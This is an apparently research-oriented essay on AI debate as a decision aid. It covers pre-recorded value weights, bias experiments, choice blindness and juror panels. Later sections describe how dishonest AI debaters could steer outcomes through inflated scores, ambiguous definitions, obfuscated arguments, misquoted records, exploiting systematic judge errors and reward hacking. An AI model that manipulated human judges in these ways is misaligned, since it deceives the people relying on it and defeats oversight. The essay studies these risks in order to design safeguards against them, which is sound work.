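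However, these people committed to a way of judging facts rather than to what they want. The child-care experiment was designed partly to separate the effects of beliefs and hopes. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so their beliefs conflicted with their hopes. An earlier, smaller experiment had found that people's judgments followed their hopes. In the reanalysis by Tierney and colleagues, judgments followed beliefs instead, so there was no wishful thinking for commitment to remove. The experiment therefore can't show whether commitment protects people when someone tries to influence their desires, as a debater would by trying to make them care more about pay.

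Removing the influence of prior beliefs isn't always an improvement. Tierney and colleagues point out that it can be rational to judge evidence in light of prior beliefs. If a study contradicts much other evidence, the most likely explanation may be a flaw in the study. Letting a favoured option influence the weights can be reasonable for a similar reason. Someone who keeps being drawn to Job A, even though their weights favour Job B, may have learned that they care more about pay than they wrote down. Fixing the weights in advance excludes this self-knowledge as well as the bias.

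### Thinking about the attributes in advance

People may get some protection from bias without committing to anything in advance. Carlson and Pearo (2004), in *Limiting predecisional distortion by prior valuation of attribute components*, studied the tendency to read new facts as favouring whichever option is ahead. According to Carlson and Bond, people who had looked through the options' possible features beforehand did not distort the facts in this way, unlike people who hadn't. The prepared group also spent less time evaluating attributes whose features they had already seen, which suggests that they had decided what they thought of those features before either option could take the lead.

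Carlson and Bond then tested whether similar preparation would reduce the effect of three outside influences. The backpack experiment, with its dollar bills and clouds, was the first of four. In the second, students imagined they had booked two beach holidays and could take only one. One resort was average in every respect, and the other combined very good features with very bad ones. Students asked which booking to keep chose differently from students asked which to cancel, even though the two questions are equivalent.

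The other two experiments used a decoy. Students chose between Hotel A and Hotel B, and some could also choose Hotel C, which was worse than Hotel B but not clearly worse than Hotel A. Decoys like this reliably make the better version more popular, even though they give nobody a reason to want it more. The prepared students read a list of hotel features in the third experiment and wrote their own list in the fourth.

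| What varied | Students analysed | Option counted | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar bills or clouds on the page | 68 | Cheaper backpack | 46.7% or 11.1% | 7.1% or 28.6% |
| Keep one booking or cancel one | 204 | Average resort | 64.2% or 44.1% | 63.6% or 60.4% |
| No decoy or a decoy, list supplied | 105 | Hotel B | 55.2% or 79.2% | 82.1% or 75.0% |
| No decoy or a decoy, own list | 169 | Hotel B | 56.3% or 76.4% | 58.1% or 60.8% |

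Without preparation, the irrelevant detail moved choices by 20 to 36 percentage points. With preparation, it moved them by about 3 points in the second and fourth experiments, and in the opposite direction in the other two. Each experiment had four groups of students, with about 17 per group in the first experiment and about 51 per group in the second. Preparation shrank the effect by about 17 points in the second and fourth experiments, which could easily be chance in either one alone. The results are more convincing together because preparation weakened or reversed the effect in all four experiments.

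The preparation may not have been neutral. When there was no decoy, reading the list of hotel features raised Hotel B's share from 55.2% to 82.1%. The list may have reminded students of things they wanted or mentioned features that Hotel B had. Either way, it seems to have changed the choice at least as much as the decoy did. Someone with a reason to promote Hotel B could have used the list to do it, and an interviewer who suggests attributes before a debate could influence a person's choice in the same way.

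Reading a list is also a much weaker step than recording weights. The students didn't have to say which features they liked or how much comfort mattered compared with price, and nothing held them to whatever they had privately decided. The nearest equivalent in the job example is describing what 0 and 100 mean for each attribute, before anyone gives a weight. If reading a list helps, recording weights might help more.

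The third experiment suggests that recording value weights might not reduce bias by itself. All of its students, including those who didn't read the list, divided 100 points among location, pool and services before they chose a hotel, which is something like recording value weights. Yet among those who hadn't read the list, the decoy added 24 percentage points to Hotel B's share. Carlson and Bond had worried that stating weights might make students more consistent, so in the fourth experiment they asked for the weights after the choice. The decoy worked about as well as before.

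These weights were poor by the standards of decision analysis because the students gave them without fixed ranges. More importantly, nobody used them, since the students divided their points, then looked at the hotels and picked whichever they liked. A formula would have multiplied the scores of Hotels A and B by the stated weights, so the decoy could have influenced the result only by changing those scores. If writing weights down does little by itself, most of the protection has to come from applying them.

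### Debates that record where the judge started

In two recent debate experiments, judges gave an answer before the debate began. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. For each of several claims, participants first said whether it was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. They then either questioned two AI debaters over three rounds or talked with a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. Afterwards they answered again.

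Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with the single adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by 6.9 points after debates and finished 15.2 points ahead of similar judges who had talked with the adviser. Sceptical judges improved by 7 points after debates but finished only 4.7 points ahead of similar judges who had the adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

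*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a similar experiment with 507 people, on less familiar subjects such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Before reading anything, participants gave their general belief about the subject, then picked one of two specific statements and rated their confidence. The debaters never saw these answers, so they couldn't adapt their arguments to the judge's starting point.

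The experimenters divided the 507 participants among five protocols, so the main result concerns only some of them. Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate and answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 switching from the wrong statement to the right one and four switching the other way. Eighty people had a single adviser instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 away from it. The adviser nevertheless raised their average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 points for the debate.

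The debate's advantage may come partly from the debate group starting below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are also close enough that chance could explain the difference in groups of this size. The switches are better evidence because they show how the same people's answers changed.

Both experiments support the idea that debate can correct a person's mistakes about facts without simply pushing them toward a view, but they don't show that recording a starting position helps protect against that pressure. Everyone in both experiments stated a starting position, whether they then heard from two debaters or one adviser, so recording it can't explain why debate did better. The experimenters would have needed a comparison group that skipped this step to measure its effect.

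Recording an answer also seems to commit people to it only weakly. In 140 of the sessions that Rahman, Issaka and colleagues ran, the judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. The judges kept their answer in only about half of these sessions, even though they had written it down minutes earlier. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent present seems to have done more to keep judges from abandoning a right answer than having written it down.

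The experimenters recorded these judges' initial beliefs to measure how far they moved, whereas the procedure described here records weights to decide the result. They did not want to hold judges to their first answers, since the purpose of the debate is to change a false belief about, for example, nuclear fusion. For beliefs about facts, movement towards the truth counts as success, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments* gives this as the reason for avoiding subjective questions. A debate on a subjective question could show that people had changed their minds, but not that they now judged better. The researchers plan to study such questions separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

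The AI judges in that experiment show what can go wrong when a judge holds a position too firmly. The experimenters instructed some of them to start from a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A judge should hold firmly to the person's weights, but it can't judge the facts well if it is equally rigid about them. It may therefore be safer not to show the weights to an AI judge that scores the attributes.

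### Where the chain of evidence breaks

The case for the procedure needs several separate claims to be true, and the experiments bear on different ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| People bend their criteria to suit an option they favour | Job-choice experiments by Simon and colleagues; the hiring experiments, whose results Tierney and colleagues could not reproduce | Choices that people have to live with |
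| Committing to criteria first prevents this | Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment; Ebersole, for standards of evidence | Commitment to value weights |
| Thinking about attributes first blocks irrelevant influences | Carlson and Pearo; Carlson and Bond | Influences that take the form of an argument |
| Judges who have stated a position can still learn from a debate | Rahman, Issaka and colleagues; *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Questions that depend on values |
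| Applying recorded weights produces decisions that people stand by | None | The whole claim |

The evidence for the commitment claim is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because one of the two sources is a small experiment and the other concerns a different kind of commitment. The final claim matters most, because even if the others are all true, the procedure could still give people answers they come to regret.

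### An experiment that would test the whole procedure

A direct test needs a decision that people care about and that experimenters can control. Real job offers would be ideal but hard to arrange. Weekend trips are more practical, because the experimenters could draw some participants at random and pay for the trip that won their debate. The experiment could run like this:

1. Participants set ranges for attributes such as comfort, travel time and things to do, and give swing weights. They do this twice, a few days apart, so that the experimenters know how much each person's weights vary when nobody is trying to change them.
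2. Software builds two trips for each person, so that one leads by about 6 points under that person's own weights.
3. A week later, two AI systems debate the trips. Each side presents some facts whose proper effect on the scores the experimenters have worked out in advance. One side, chosen at random, also makes a speech about priorities that contains no facts about either trip.
4. The participant, or the formula, decides which trip wins.
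5. Two weeks later, participants give their weights again and choose between two new trips.

The participants would reach the decision in one of four ways:

| Group | Weights given before the debate | How the winner is decided |
|---|---|---|
| No record | No | The person picks |
| Hidden record | Yes, but out of sight during the debate | The person picks |
| Visible record | Yes, and on the screen throughout | The person picks |
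| Binding record | Yes, and on the screen throughout | The person scores the attributes and the formula applies the weights |

Comparing the no-record and hidden-record groups would show whether thinking about priorities helps by itself, as the backpack and hotel experiments suggest. The visible record adds a reminder, and the binding record removes the freedom to ignore it. People in the policy experiment by Moore and colleagues seem to have used that freedom a great deal. The software can't build trips around the weights of participants who haven't given any, so those participants could judge trips built for someone else, though this would make the comparison rougher.

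The experimenters can measure the speech's influence without knowing which trip is right for anyone. They assign the speech to a side at random, so they can compare how often a trip wins when the speech supports it with how often it wins when the speech opposes it. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the speech has an influence of 10 percentage points. A speech with no facts should have no influence on someone whose priorities are settled.

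This measure gives the binding record an unfair advantage. The formula ignores any change in the weights, so the speech can't affect the result by changing them, and finding that it didn't would prove only that the formula works. The experimenters should also check whether the speech changed the attribute scores. If people who hear a moving speech about comfort start giving the more comfortable trip 85 for comfort instead of 70, the speech is still influencing the result through the scores. The planted facts provide a standard for how much each score should have changed.

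The experiment also has to include speeches that should change people's weights. Otherwise, a procedure that blocks every change would look perfect. Beforehand, a separate group could read a range of considerations alone, with several days to think and no debate. Some considerations would lead most of the group to revise their weights and keep the new ones. Debaters in the main experiment would then use those considerations in some debates and empty speeches in others. A good procedure should stop empty speeches from changing people's weights without making people ignore the considerations that the first group accepted on reflection.

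The follow-up after two weeks tests whether people stand by the result. In the job-choice experiment by Simon and colleagues, most of the relative shift in weights faded within a week, so two weeks should be enough for many passing changes to fade. Asking about new trips makes it harder for people to repeat their earlier choice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, 89 people similarly read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Experimenters could use the choices about new trips to estimate each person's later priorities and check how often those priorities favour the trip that won the debate. Persuasion can last longer than two weeks, though, so agreement with a later choice is evidence of a considered change but not proof.

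Such an experiment would have to be large. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* reports that at least 200 people were needed to detect a medium-sized effect, with 20 in each of ten groups. Suppose the speech has an influence of 10 points with a hidden record and none with a binding one. With evenly matched trips, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires roughly 780 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of record and speech, or about 3,100 people for a single comparison. If the influence were 20 points, about 770 people in total would be enough. Having each person judge several debates would reduce the number, but the first debate might affect how they judged the next.

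Several results would count against the procedure. If the empty speech had no influence even on people without a record, there would be little to protect them from. If the visible record worked as well as the binding one, people could keep the final decision without losing any protection. The most damaging result would be for participants' later priorities to agree less often with the binding record's results than with freely made choices. In that case, the record would have prevented changes of mind that people were right to make.

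## How debaters can steer the outcome with the weights fixed

A binding record stops a debater from winning by changing the person's weights, but the debater can still argue about everything else that goes into the totals. In the job example, Job A is 6 points behind and family time has a weight of 0.5, so adding 12 points to Job A's family score would close the gap. If the debater for Job A gets that score raised from 30 to just over 42, Job A wins with the person's weights unchanged. The debater could also persuade the judge to add 6 points to Job A's family score and take 6 from Job B's, which would tie the jobs at 57. Few people could say confidently whether a job deserves 74 or 80 for family time.

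To close the 6-point gap through a single score, the debater has to change that score by 6 divided by its weight, which is 12 points for family time, 20 for interest or 30 for pay. Exaggeration is therefore most effective on the attribute the person cares about most. Here that is family time, which is also much harder to check than a salary.

The table shows this opening and four others. None of them changes how the three recorded attributes count against one another.

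| Opening | What the debater for Job A achieves | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original scores stand | 54 | 60 |
| Inflated score | Job A gets 43 for family time | 60.5 | 60 |
| Redefined attribute | Only weekends count as family time, and both jobs get 60 | 69 | 50 |
| New attribute | Career prospects get a weight of 0.1, with 90 for Job A and 30 for Job B | 57.6 | 57 |
| Stretched range | 100 for family time now means having no job at all | 49 | 46.7 |
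| New option | Job A comes with Fridays off, at four fifths of the salary | 62.4 | 60 |

### Inflated scores and shifting definitions

The obvious safeguard against inflated scores is to make debaters justify every change against the written meanings of 0 and 100, and to let the opponent challenge it. But a challenge works only if the judge acts on it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examines 12 debates about logic problems in which an AI judge picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. This risk remains even though current models make fewer logical errors, because the judge here is a person.

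The opponent may also fail to find the flaw in an argument. The debater for Job A could break family time down into forty claims about things like train times and school holidays, all plausible and one false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem: a debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that an opponent who knows there is a mistake still can't locate it. In the paper's alternative, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to pick one to attack. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says it is unclear whether anyone can build debaters that play this version efficiently.

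A cruder rule would limit each side to a few claims per attribute and change a score only when there is evidence for doing so. It would ignore anything that is hard to document. For example, if Job A's manager does let parents leave early, the score won't reflect that, because it won't be in any contract.

Redefining an attribute is harder to catch, because the debater doesn't have to say anything false. Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 wrong verdicts on a set of general-knowledge questions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used the reading that suited its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise notes that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language in OpenAI's earlier experiments with people.

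A debater may be able to steer the outcome through the definition of "family time", such as whether it includes weekends. The fuller record for the two jobs mentions both evenings and weekends, so a debater can't simply drop the evenings. But it describes only the two ends of the scale and gives no score for a job with late evenings and free weekends. A debater who gets to define the middle of the scale can choose a definition that favours their side. The person could prevent some of this by scoring a few imaginary jobs before the debate, and the judge should hold both sides to one definition for both jobs. Buhl and colleagues mention cross-examination as a way of penalising debaters whose claims are inconsistent with each other. Scoring imaginary jobs makes the interview longer, however, and those jobs may turn out to be nothing like the real ones.

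### New attributes, ranges and options

Splitting an attribute and changing its range can distort weights by accident during the interview. In a debate, someone may do either on purpose.

The debater for Job A has good reason to propose adding "career prospects" as an attribute, because the person may have forgotten it. If the judge gives it a weight of 0.1 and reduces the other weights by a tenth to make room, Job A wins by 0.6 points. But better prospects mostly mean more pay and more interesting work later, so the new attribute may count Job A's existing advantages twice. Splitting pay into salary and pension causes the same double counting if the pension gets its own weight.

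One safeguard is to make the parts of a split attribute share the original weight, and to list new attributes beside the result without weighting them. Leaving new attributes unweighted works badly when the person overlooked something that matters to them. If they never thought about commuting and one of the jobs is two hours away, the total will be wrong, however carefully the judge scored everything else.

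In the table's range example, widening the scale for family time shrinks the difference between the two jobs' scores. Suppose the old 100, which meant being home by four with every weekend free, becomes about 67 on the new scale. Job A's family score then falls from 30 to 20 and Job B's from 80 to about 53. Job B's advantage on family time drops from 25 weighted points to about 17, while Job A's advantages on interest and pay still total 19, so Job A now comes out ahead. The person's weight for family time should have risen with the range, but the rule against changing the weights prevents that.

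The ranges therefore need to be fixed along with the weights. If an option falls outside a range, the judge can give it a score below 0 or above 100. A guaranteed salary of £20,000 would score −100 for pay and take 20 points off a job's total. But for someone who needs £45,000 to pay the mortgage, £20,000 is probably much worse than −100.

Like the hotel decoy, a third job can change the totals of the first two only by changing their scores, but a debater can still win by proposing a better option than those already being considered. For example, a debater could propose Job A with Fridays off, even though nobody has offered it. It would pay £46,400, which scores 32, and if the judge gives it 70 for family time, it beats Job B by 2.4 points. Debaters can also remove options, for instance by claiming that an offer is about to expire, or by both keeping quiet about a third job that is better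 than either of theirs.

The person could close the list of options before the debate and admit a new option only with proof that it is available. But Irving and colleagues' holiday argument relies on debaters being free to name somewhere better than Alaska or Bali. With a closed list, the debate can find only the best of the options the person already had.

### This record and the next one

Hiding the weights from the debaters only partly protects against exaggeration about the attributes with the most weight, because a debater can guess much about the weights from the attributes and from what most parents want.

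People who use such a system regularly will record their weights more than once, so a speech about financial security that has no effect on today's result may affect the answers they give next month. Suppose each session moves 0.02 of weight from family time to pay. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, the total never exceeds 0.04, and Job B stays ahead. If only a quarter fades, the total passes 0.06 at the fifth session, and Job B loses its lead. The chatbot experiments don't show which rate is more realistic, since some of the changes they produced faded quickly and others lasted.

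According to a comment on *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, a debater rewarded only for winning the current debate isn't trying to have any long-term effect. It isn't trying to avoid one either, so small side effects could still add up if they all push in the same direction. A company that rewarded its system for results over many sessions would make this worse. The person can protect themselves by waiting some days after a debate before giving new weights, and by comparing the new weights with the first record as well as the latest. However, this comparison will flag slow changes made for good reasons as readily as changes caused by the debaters.

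### When the judge has a reason to ignore the rules

These safeguards all assume that the judge follows the rules and picks the better answer to the question. *Optimal play*, the source of the imaginary debate about 2 + 2, gives a reason to doubt this for consequentialist judges, who do whatever they expect to have the best results. Such a judge picks the verdict that is best by their own values. This seldom conflicts with the rules when little is at stake. But very capable debaters nearly always know something more valuable than the answer, so they can raise the stakes whenever they like.

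One commenter objects that the judge could read the plan for improving the world, use it, and still name 4 as the correct answer. The author replies that the debaters are still in training, so the verdict affects what they say in future. If someone in a burning building asks when to have lunch, and one debater suggests one o'clock while the other mentions the fire, most people would want to reward the second. The author expects debaters who know that training has ended to go back to answering the question, provided the effect on training was their only good argument for ignoring it.

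In the job example, the stakes don't depend on training, because the person has to live with the result. The post suggests that limiting the possible answers would mostly solve the problem in practice. Here the person can choose only Job A or Job B, so a debater can't change the subject to world peace. But the debater for Job A can still argue that the person wrote the record on a tired evening three weeks ago, and that obeying it means spending years in a job they no longer want. If the person is convinced, they no longer think the job the record favours is the best one by their values, and an instruction to follow the record works only if they are willing to obey it. The author remarks in the comments that humans can't make binding commitments in advance, and that saying the words doesn't count as making one.

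Even when a formula applies the weights, debaters can still influence the scores that the person supplies. Someone who now wants Job A can give it 43 for family time, perhaps without realising that their preference is affecting the score. The author expects less trouble when a judge rules on one small step at a time, since the judge may see the conclusion that they should break the rules without seeing the argument for it. Scoring a single attribute with the totals hidden has some of the same benefit. The author also discusses using a third AI system to argue for following the rules, but considers this highly unreliable because a debater can plan around any argument that system is likely to make.

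The commenter's objection suggests that it may be better to ask the person two questions. First they help work out which job the record favours, and then they say which job they want. Someone who knows they can take Job A anyway has less reason to distort the scores. The drawback is that the person no longer has to follow the record, and may choose a job because of a moving speech. But they will at least see that they are departing from what they wrote.

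The author is over 99% confident that the problem exists for perfect debaters with consequentialist judges, and about 70% confident that it has no trivial fix and matters in practice. The post reports no experiment. The author worries most that a judge will sometimes be right to break the rules. It is hard to tell afterwards whether the judge had a good reason or was manipulated by a debater, and the same difficulty arises when a person sets aside an old record.

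### People who defend answers they never gave

Comparing a decision with the record helps only if the record still contains what the person wrote, and people may not notice if it has been changed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, using a paper survey of moral opinions and a magic trick that reversed two of each person's answers. When participants saw the altered survey moments later, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

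People can fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the other face, and 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. Some people justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people may even like the swapped-in option more right after the swap.

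The effect also appears when people rate AI systems. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and the experimenters swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine of them didn't notice any of the swaps, or at least didn't report any. The texts were unfamiliar and the participants had little reason to care about them, so the result is weaker evidence about someone's views on their own family.

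How often people correct altered answers varies a lot between experiments. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of the changes to their political answers in the first experiment and 41% in the second. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, they corrected 61%, though 72% of people accepted at least one of three altered answers. Correcting an answer didn't necessarily mean suspecting that someone had changed it. Of the 54 participants, 46 either accepted the changes or thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

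No experiment has altered a record of value weights, but the risk that people would accept an altered weight as their own looks at least as serious as it is for other answers. The alterations in *Self-delivered misinformation* averaged more than half the length of the scale, and people saw them soon after answering. Someone who wrote 0.50 for family time three weeks ago could easily accept 0.44. A written reason beside the weight might not help much, since "the children are small" fits either number.

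The record's safety can't depend on the person's memory, so the debaters, and preferably the company that runs them, should have no way of editing it. The person can keep a paper copy or give one to somebody they trust. Software can also calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and check it before the debate. But a debater can exploit choice blindness without editing the file. It can misquote the record, for example by saying "you told us pay was your second priority", so the judge's screen should show the original entry whenever a debater refers to it. Corrections should be added as dated entries that leave the original in place, although this makes honest mistakes slower to fix.

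If people will defend the opposite of a moral opinion they gave moments earlier, as in these experiments, the original opinion may not have meant much, and the same may be true of a recorded weight. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people treat a survey in their own handwriting as evidence of what they think. Even with an unaltered record, then, someone might stick to 0.5 mainly because they see it on the page. But *Aligning to Illusions* offers some evidence that original choices mean something, because some people who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted the response they had first chosen.

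### Debaters who look for a judge's mistakes

Even if the record is secure and the judge is honest, the judge can still make ordinary errors of judgement, and a debater trained to win will tend to find them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, as showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues call for solutions and argue that what matters is how a judge does on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, rather than on average.

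The forum post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by researchers at AISI, explains that trained debaters may learn to steer nearly every debate towards questions the person gets wrong, even if those make up only 1% of the questions the person normally meets. For instance, if someone judges most things about a job well but always overestimates how much flexible hours will help them, the debate may end up being entirely about flexible hours. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about research done by AI agents, where the mistakes that remain after optimisation are the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

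The AISI post proposes a partial fix. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and her opponent, Bob, may overrule the human's answers to a small fraction of questions. Alice then wins only if her argument would hold up no matter which small fraction of answers the human got wrong. The post admits that it is hard to know which set of questions to measure the fraction against, because normal questions are so different from the ones that arise in debates. The fix also suits debates with a vast number of small questions much better than a choice between two jobs. The job example has only six attribute scores, and if Bob could overrule even one, he could reduce Job B's family score to 0 and its total to 20.

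Experiments suggest that debaters can sway judges, but only to a limited extent. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, rhetorical tricks moved judges' verdicts even though judges earned a bonus for naming the right culprit. The estimated effects of the four kinds of trick ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study had too few judges to establish the effect of any one kind by itself.

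AI judges are persuadable too. *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* (Legal Futures) reports an experiment in which AI systems prosecuted, defended and judged court cases. Across 20 models, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme match-ups. Some of this advantage is appropriate because a better advocate may find better arguments, but facts, such as those of a court case or the hours in a job, don't depend on who presents them.

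There is also evidence that having an opponent helps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained AI systems on mathematics problems with another AI as judge. A system trained alone learned to earn high marks from the judge without solving the problems correctly, and training by debate reduced this. The researchers could measure the improvement because the problems had known answers. Family-time scores have no known answers, so the same check could not show whether debaters had learned to inflate them.

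### Whether a panel of judges would help

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury might protect against the errors of a single judge. In a debate about someone's own life, jurors can't vote on the overall verdict without bringing in their own priorities. If three of five jurors would take Job A, that mostly shows what those three would do. But a jury could still help score the attributes, where the aim is to apply the person's definitions correctly.

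How much it helps depends on whether the jurors make different mistakes. Suppose each juror's score for family time is typically off by 10 points (one standard deviation). If their errors are independent, the average of seven jurors is off by only 3.8 points. If r is the correlation between any two jurors' errors, the error of an average of n jurors is

10 × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

With a correlation of 0.7, seven jurors are still off by 8.6 points, and with 0.95 they are off by 9.8. AI judges can be this correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in panels of Qwen3 models on one test and 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax models. Those figures are for right and wrong verdicts, so scores out of 100 might behave differently. Mixing models from different companies didn't make the errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel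 of three small models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

Letting jurors talk to each other can make their verdicts less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested panels of three copies of the same AI model. A lone juror with the right answer switched to the wrong one 25.8% of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, where lone jurors switched 18.7% of the time when they were right and 25.8% when they were wrong. Increasing the panel from three jurors to seven made no reliable difference.

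Most of the improvement in human judges' accuracy came from the debate, not from voting as a group. Groups that voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more, compared with about 45% before the debate. Individual judges in much the same data were right about 61% of the time after a debate. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy.

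A panel seems most useful for the parts of a score that don't require knowing the person, such as how often Job B will call its staff in at weekends. Several jurors could estimate that independently, and the person could then judge how much family time they would lose. A debater who wants to inflate a score will probably concentrate on the person's judgement, because no panel checks it.

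## What the person loses when the weights cannot change

Protecting the scores and the record from debaters is worthwhile only if the recorded weights are worth keeping. Suppose the debate reminds the person that their mother will need paid care within a few years. After thinking about it for a week, they decide they want to help pay. Pay should now have a weight of 0.3 and family time 0.4, which puts Job A ahead by 60 to 56. The speech about financial security could produce the same weights. A binding record blocks both changes, so the person gets Job B in either case.

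### The case for fixing the weights

Someone who wants the record to be binding could argue as follows:

1. The weights the person gave before the debate are their own.
2. A change of weights during the debate is probably manipulated, meaning that it bypasses or exploits the person's judgement.
3. The person can't tell which changes are manipulated and which they have good reason to stand by.
4. So the weights from before the debate should decide.

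It's fair to call the earlier weights the person's own, even if the interview helped to construct them. But someone who changes their mind after careful thought owns the new weights just as much. The argument for fixing the weights works only if the earlier ones are more truly the person's own, and coming first doesn't make them so. For example, a person may give pay a low weight because their parents thought it vulgar to discuss money, and may never have questioned this until the debate.

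Nobody has measured whether most changes during a debate result from manipulation. The chatbot experiments show that people's priorities and verdicts can change, but not what share of those changes people would endorse on reflection. Some suspicion is reasonable because a debater trained to win chooses arguments for their effect on the judge, but good arguments also affect judges.

Even if most changes are manipulated, fixing the weights may not be the safer policy. Let p be the probability that a change is manipulated, M the harm of acting on a manipulated change, and C the harm of ignoring a considered one. Fixing the weights does less harm on average when

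p × M > (1 − p) × C

If p is 0.7, fixing the weights is the better choice unless C is more than about 2.3 times M. When either mistake means taking the slightly worse of two jobs, the harms are similar and fixing the weights looks sensible. But if the considered change is about whether the person can pay for their mother's care, C may be much larger than M.

People often fail to notice that something has influenced them, like the participants who defended moral opinions they had never given. But some changes are easy to check. If a debater points out that two of the person's answers contradict each other, anyone can repeat the arithmetic. And if people can't recognise manipulation, that is also a reason to doubt the recorded weights, because advertisers, employers and earlier conversations with chatbots may have shaped them without the person noticing.

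The argument supports a presumption in favour of the record, because the person gave those weights calmly, but good reasons can overturn it. To make the record binding, the argument would have to show that a person's past values have authority over their present ones.

### Contradictions and forgotten attributes

The recorded weights imply that a 10-point improvement in family time is worth £5,000 a year. Suppose the debater for Job A points out that the person recently turned down a four-day week, which would have cost them £4,000 and raised their family time by 20 points. That improvement was worth £10,000 by the recorded weights, so either turning it down was a mistake or the weight for family time is too high. The interview software couldn't have detected this conflict because it had no record of the four-day week.

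Noticing a contradiction doesn't by itself change what someone values. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter from a philosophical book about how people acquire values, Callard (2018) considers a woman who realises that caring about her appearance interferes with her commitment to equality. She may conclude that she should care less about her appearance, yet still care just as much. Similarly, the four-day week gives the person a reason to reconsider their weights, but it doesn't entitle a debater to supply new ones. The person may decide that their weights were right and they should have taken the shorter week.

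A debate can also reveal an attribute the person had never thought of. Suppose they learn that Job A would let them organise their own work, whereas Job B's manager checks every step. They hadn't listed independence, but now that someone has mentioned it, they find that they care about it. Job A scores 80 on independence and Job B scores 10. If independence gets a weight of w and the other weights shrink in proportion to make room, Job B's lead becomes

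6 × (1 − w) − 70 × w

This reaches zero when w is about 0.08. A forgotten attribute can therefore reverse the choice even if it matters much less than anything on the original list.

People seem to discover many of their criteria while looking at options, especially when the decision is unfamiliar. For *ChoiceMates*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people and watched them spend half an hour on a choice such as which robot vacuum to buy or which hobby to take up. The participants wanted a wide range of views, but they also needed to develop their own standards for judging what they found.

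The researchers then built a system in which several AI agents each favour one option and explain what they value about it. One agent, playing a professional photographer, recommends a Canon camera for its quality, durability and battery. The user can question the agents, have several of them reply at once, and save the criteria that seem important. Twelve people tried this system, web search and a commercial system with several AI agents. With the researchers' system, they felt more confident in and satisfied with their decisions than with web search, and thought they made better decisions than with the commercial system.

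Twelve is a small sample, and people can be satisfied with a camera without having chosen well. The agents also suggested criteria, so a camera company could use the same design to make buyers care about whatever its cameras do best. Still, the interviews suggest that people can't always complete a record in advance. This is less of a problem for someone comparing jobs in a field they know than for someone deciding whether to move abroad for the first time.

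### Experiences that change what people want

No debater can tell the person everything relevant about an attribute, because some of it has to be experienced. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others despise. Someone can read any number of descriptions of durian, but they won't know what it tastes like, or how much they will value the taste, until they try it.

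The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many of life's biggest choices are like this. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019), a summary of her book, defines an experience as epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes a core preference or how they define themselves. A transformative experience is both. Having a first child, emigrating and joining the military can all be transformative experiences.

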